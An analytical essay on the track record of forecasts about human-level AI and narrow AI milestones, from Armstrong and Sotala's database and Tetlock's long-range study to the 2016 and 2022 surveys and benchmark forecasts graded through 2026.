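The predictions varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts. About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence for this explanation. Most of the predictions fell outside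 that range, and twenty is a round number.

#### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts make nearly identical predictions, came from a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the database didn't record whether a forecaster was an expert. It recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken this entry to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and they agree that this was an error.

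As a result, some people appeared in both groups. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, for instance, counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. The journalist who wrote the *Life* article was among the experts, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not.

Armstrong then redid the analysis using people's occupations:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | Over 75 years away |
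|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some contain only a few predictions. AI researchers outside the AGI community predicted a wait of more than 75 years almost as often as a wait of 10 to 25 years. The table doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, so their optimism could have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

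#### Do people predict AI just before they die?

Another theory is that forecasters hope AI will save them from death and therefore expect it to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and the data didn't support it. Only 12 of the predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that date to thirty years after it.

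These results all depend on who was in the database. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. MIRI also suspects that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a date, while those who thought it was centuries away saw no reason to write about it.

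#### Hard work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between AI that needs only hard work and money and AI that needs new ideas. People can predict the results of hard work fairly well, and even video game release dates are usually not wildly wrong. New ideas are much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a major conjecture, even though they know exactly what has to be proved. Forecasting AI is harder still, because nobody can say in advance which ideas are missing.

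Some forecasters predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power. That method works only if building such AI requires no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasters often didn't argue for this assumption.

### Long-range forecasts on other subjects

Predictions of AI might be unusually bad, or long-range forecasting might be hard in general. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead, but he could learn very little from the historical record.

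Vague wording makes some early forecasts hard to judge. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and it was only about 4% too high. But a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, because it's unclear whether Deep Blue counts. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious guess. In most cases nobody had asked other people the same questions or worked out what a simple trend would predict, so it's hard to know whether a correct forecast took any skill.

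Hardly any forecasts of 50 or 100 years are also old enough to check. A 100-year forecast would have to date from 1926 or earlier, thirty years before the Dartmouth workshop, and a 50-year forecast from 1976 or earlier. Apart from Michie's poll, the database that Armstrong and Sotala used contains only 11 predictions from before 1980.

#### Thirty-three years ahead

In *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the most famous works of futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 inventions that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the predictions, and they judged about 45% accurate, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The successes included business computers and satellite television, and the failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

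Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions, though it isn't certain they meant that this share would come true. But they also gave a separate list of "less likely" inventions odds of up to five to one, or 83%. They must have thought the main list was likelier than that, so they were far too confident.

This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that a technology will arrive within a few decades, but it is weaker evidence against predictions that one won't. A list of expected inventions leaves out any that the forecasters didn't imagine, so the score counts predicted inventions that failed to appear but not inventions that arrived unpredicted.

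#### Twenty-five years ahead

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected some of the best evidence on longer-range forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

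The main measure was the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for the others.

Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock chose slow changes that happen to a few countries in any generation, and his samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from telling risky countries from safe ones. That skill helps little with AI, where the question is when one unprecedented event will happen.

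Errors grew with time, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. If they kept growing linearly, border forecasts would become worse than always answering 50% after about 44 years, and non-specialists' nuclear forecasts after about 110. These numbers aren't meant to be taken literally, but they illustrate how much the useful range of a forecast can depend on the subject. Tetlock also asked the 1997 group how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 50 years and within 100 years, a period that ends in 2097.

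Tetlock and colleagues describe a mistake that becomes more serious over such long periods. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century, but people who add up the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI is very unlikely in any particular year can easily average the chances this way and conclude that it is very unlikely this century.

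### What the optimists' failure implies

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database had failed, all because the forecasters had expected AI too soon. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of it can be proved wrong only when its date passes. A prediction of 2200, for example, can't be proved wrong until AI arrives or that year passes. The failed predictions would therefore all be optimistic ones even if the pessimists were much further from the truth.

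The 15 predictions all failed because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so they are not 15 separate pieces of evidence. A prior based on elapsed time already accounts for this. A forecaster who starts from seventy years of failure and then lengthens the estimate because Simon, Minsky and Good were wrong counts much of the same evidence twice.

Their mistakes show that being a brilliant AI researcher doesn't make someone good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. That weakens any short forecast today that relies mainly on an insider's intuition, as well as the long forecasts of experienced researchers, including the ones Hanson collected. The criticism applies less to forecasts based on measured trends, because Simon had no series of measurements to extend. But those forecasts can also be wrong, since Moravec extrapolated computing power in 1988 and predicted human-level AI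 by 2010.

In 1960, a forecast of 100 years would have been quite a good one. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Simon's date of 1980 will have been 50 years too early, and a forecast of 2060 would be 30 years too late. If it arrives in 2050, Simon's date will have been 70 years too early, and 2060 would be 10 years too late. But the 1960 forecast now implies a wait of only 34 years. A new forecast of 100 years puts human-level AI in 2126, and the extra 66 years need a separate justification.

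## How have forecasts since 2016 scored?

Since 2016, researchers and forecasters have put dates and probabilities on dozens of narrow AI achievements, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics medal, and many of those dates have passed. Most errors in forecasts made since 2022 have been underestimates, especially of test scores, mathematics and revenue. The boldest forecasts have mostly been too early, typically by months or a few years.

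### The 32 milestones of 2016

In the first AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, as well as human-level AI. For each milestone, they gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it tried.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the survey's 50% dates with events up to early 2023. He counted six milestones that arrived early and six that arrived late (eight if even the shortest delays in his table count). He judged the researchers' dates exactly right for AI writing a high-school history essay (2023) and playing poker well enough to win the World Series (2019). He rated the survey "just right" because well-calibrated 50% dates should be too early about as often as too late.

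Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about nine milestones would be reached by February 2023, and counted ten that were. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every wait to be 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5. So they were right on average but not very accurate about individual milestones. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and slower at games and robotics.

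When AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. All nine of the milestones that Alexander could score arrived earlier than the new median dates, and the respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. They expected the poker milestone in 2027, although a program had reached it in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

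Alexander suspects that people choose a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the year. If researchers say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the event happens in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. The typical milestone date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had repeated the same wait. Some of the 2016 survey's accuracy may therefore have been luck.

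#### The tally in 2026

By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates will have passed.

| Median date given in 2016 | Reached by early 2023 | Not reached by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 (13 milestones) | 5 | Translation, phone banking, recognising an object from one picture, Go with limited practice, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, laundry |
| 2026 (15 milestones) | 6 | Learning a language from subtitled films, reading aloud like a person, picking up any game in ten minutes, mastering Atari games, a 5K race, Lego, a Top 40 song, a fake Taylor Swift song, working out the physics of a virtual world |
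| 2036 to 2066 (4 milestones) | 0 | Deciphering an unknown language, a bestselling novel, the Putnam mathematics competition, theorems worthy of a top journal |

If the 2026 dates were good medians, seven or eight of those 15 milestones should be feasible by now. Six were already feasible in early 2023, so only one or two more are needed to reach that number, and reading aloud is a strong candidate.

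The researchers were too confident about some of the other milestones. They gave nine of them at least a 90% chance of happening by 2026, so about eight should have happened by then. Four had happened by early 2023. The other five are phone banking, laundry and three kinds of video game. The games are hard to grade because the researchers were asked what would be feasible, and laboratories may have stopped trying to win at Angry Birds.

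The largest errors are in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. The forecast was therefore 40 years too late. An AI that can do this should also match the best undergraduates at the Putnam competition, which the researchers expected in 2051, with a 10% chance by 2031.

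These two errors don't prove that long forecasts are usually too long. A forecast for 2066 can't be shown to be too early until that year has passed, so the only error that can show up before then is that it was too late.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about several threats to humanity, including AI. They finished in October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

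| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress. If the four results are treated as independent, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results weren't independent, though, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them.

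The same tournament's forecasts for climate technology were far too high, so the forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. As individuals, neither did better than a formula that continued the existing trend, and the median of everyone's forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favours such a formula, but the results still give little support for overriding a trend based on one's own judgement.

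The superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than the experts did, with a median of 2060 compared with 2046, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's timelines with the institute. To count, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, and the five AI specialists who answered put it at 9%. One team explained that people with short timelines were projecting from very recent trends, while those with long timelines remembered 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

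### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 unusually bullish people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest, forecast AI progress for the coming year. Epoch AI reports that they predicted results well on tests related to AI research. This was partly because some of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers.

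Todd's October 2026 review covers the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, gave forecasts that were more bullish than most but still much too low.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 421 forecasters: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 forecasters: Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
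| 421 forecasters: SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 forecasters: yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 421 forecasters: Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
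| Superforecasters: yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030. The review gives two reasons why these forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a forecast between that trend and the older one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both judgements looked cautious at the time.

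Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, by about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

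#### Time horizons

LEAP's panel made a similar mistake about time horizons in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, the long-run pace since 2019. METR had already published evidence that the pace since 2024 was much faster. On 8 May, it measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the panel had expected by December came within three weeks.

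Cotra, who placed third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, fell short by less. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. It also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. By 5 March Cotra thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

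The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November, so the January forecast was too low, though the result is at the edge of the stated range. The March correction may prove too high, because the horizon would have to more than double in the last weeks of the year to reach 100 hours.

### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised this to 75% in July 2026 as more data came in, and the next month *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70 to 90%. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start.

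The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI also sped up programmers less than the scenario assumed, mainly because its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start was too high. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction at the end of 2025, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, against the $38 billion that the scenario gave the largest AI company.

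In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that one important measure, the speed-up METR attributed to AI at Anthropic, was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

An overestimate of this size only slightly supports the case for a long wait. The scenario ran from April 2025 to the end of 2027, or 2.7 years. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would take 4.2 years and finish in mid-2029. For them to take a century, progress would have to run at less than 3% of that pace.

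#### Company leaders and other bold claims

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public claims. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of them had come true, a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The site marks these four as misses:

- Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code before the end of 2025.
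- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.

Five claims chosen for their prominence can't establish how often company leaders are wrong. The site's grading is also debatable. It counts Hinton's claim as false because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but that growth only indicates whether hospitals replaced radiologists, and Hinton was also predicting how well AI would read scans.

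Some of the failed claims were just too early. Todd suggests that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's prediction, at 60%, that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. OpenAI published its solution to one about eight months after the deadline.

Sceptics have also had successes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. But he also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee what AI would do in mathematics this year.

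### From test scores to arrival dates

All this makes a long list of underestimates, but it contains less evidence than its length suggests. Most of the recent ones come from a period of about 18 months, and the questions overlap. A better reasoning model raises scores in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity together, and revenue follows. If *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they are worth only

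*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2, and a thousand would be worth 1.25. The misses by Todd, Cotra and LEAP's panel may therefore amount to little more than one observation, that the faster trend after 2024 continued when many people expected it to fade.

Whether forecasts prove too high or too low also depends on the questions. The 2016 list included many games and physical tasks, on which AI has progressed slowly, and its forecast errors were roughly balanced. The newer lists are mostly mathematics and programming, which AI companies train for, and most of their forecasts were too low. An analysis that Open Philanthropy published of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that the same forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and to a lesser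 extent the economic measures. In a tournament about household robots, the optimists might well have scored poorly.

Errors about benchmarks also don't translate directly into errors about arrival dates. In the institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI found a similar result when it compared forecasters with early and late HLMI dates. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Grace, who led the 2016 survey, regards such expert guesses as only weak evidence.

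Levermore takes the 2016 survey's record on milestones as a slight reason to trust the same researchers' other forecasts to within a factor of 1.5. Their median forecast was 45 years for HLMI, which gives a range of 2046 to 2084, and 122 years for full automation of labour, which gives 2097 to 2199. These ranges don't overlap, so we can't use a good record on milestones to choose between the two long forecasts.

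The long forecasts didn't change much with early progress either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly surveyed in 2019 gave a median of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, with no significant change from 2016.

The recent errors count against long forecasts that rely on near-term progress being slow. A superforecaster who chose 2060 because language models seemed unlikely to soon master competition mathematics no longer has that reason. Rising test scores don't count against the view of someone like Erdil, who expects them to rise quickly but doubts that they measure usefulness. Revenue is more of a problem for that view, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them, and even the bullish group of 421 forecasters underestimated revenue by half.

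### A two-year test for a 100-year forecast

Waiting until 2126 to score a 100-year forecast is impractical, but the forecaster can say what the same view implies for the next two years. The forecaster first has to explain why the wait will be so long, because different explanations imply different results by December 2028. Suppose again that human-level AI needs a horizon of ten working years.

| View | METR's 50% horizon in December 2028 | OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work in December 2028 |
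|---|---|---|
| Fast progress continues everywhere | About 4,000 hours | About 10 hours |
| METR's trend returns to its old seven-month pace | About 430 hours | No clear prediction |
| AI takes a century because progress has nearly stopped | About 45 hours | About 20 minutes |
| AI takes a century because real work lags far behind benchmarks | About 4,000 hours | About 20 minutes |

For METR's tasks, the fast view starts from 40 hours and uses the current doubling time of 3.6 months. For OpenAI's work, it starts from October's figure of 16 minutes and assumes the 80% horizon will double every five months, as the 50% horizon has. The century-long views spread the remaining doublings evenly over 100 years.

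A test is useful when the rival views predict different results. Suppose someone thinks fast progress and a near-stop are equally likely, and puts the chance of METR's horizon passing 160 hours by the end of 2028 at 90% on the fast view and 10% on the near-stop view. If the horizon passes 160 hours, the probability of the near-stop view drops from 50% to 10%. If it doesn't, that probability rises to 90%. Passing 160 hours would not test the view that real work lags behind, because that view also predicts a long horizon on METR's tasks, so only the last column can test it.

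In the tournament, the superforecasters predicted later arrival dates than the experts and also gave Olympiad gold a lower probability, 2.3% against 8.6%. When AI reached the gold-medal standard, the result favoured the experts' view by a factor of 3.7. That is useful evidence, but it wouldn't by itself persuade someone who began with strong reasons to expect the later date.

A forecast based only on an elapsed-time prior can barely be tested. After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule gives human-level AI a 2.7% chance of arriving in the next two years, so another two years of failure would hardly change the forecast. The rule doesn't cover time horizons or revenue, so someone who relies on it would have to add predictions about those before the next two years could count for or against the forecast.

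Forecasters should give ranges as well as single numbers, and the ranges should be wide. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, and was surprised at how narrow many were. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

They also need to agree in advance on what to do if a measure stops working. In March, Cotra already doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of 2026, and measuring a 4,000-hour horizon would require tasks that take a person two years. The share of real research tasks that agents finish unaided may be easier to keep measuring if OpenAI keeps publishing it and sets aside a fixed sample of tasks, so that changes in what researchers delegate don't distort the comparison.
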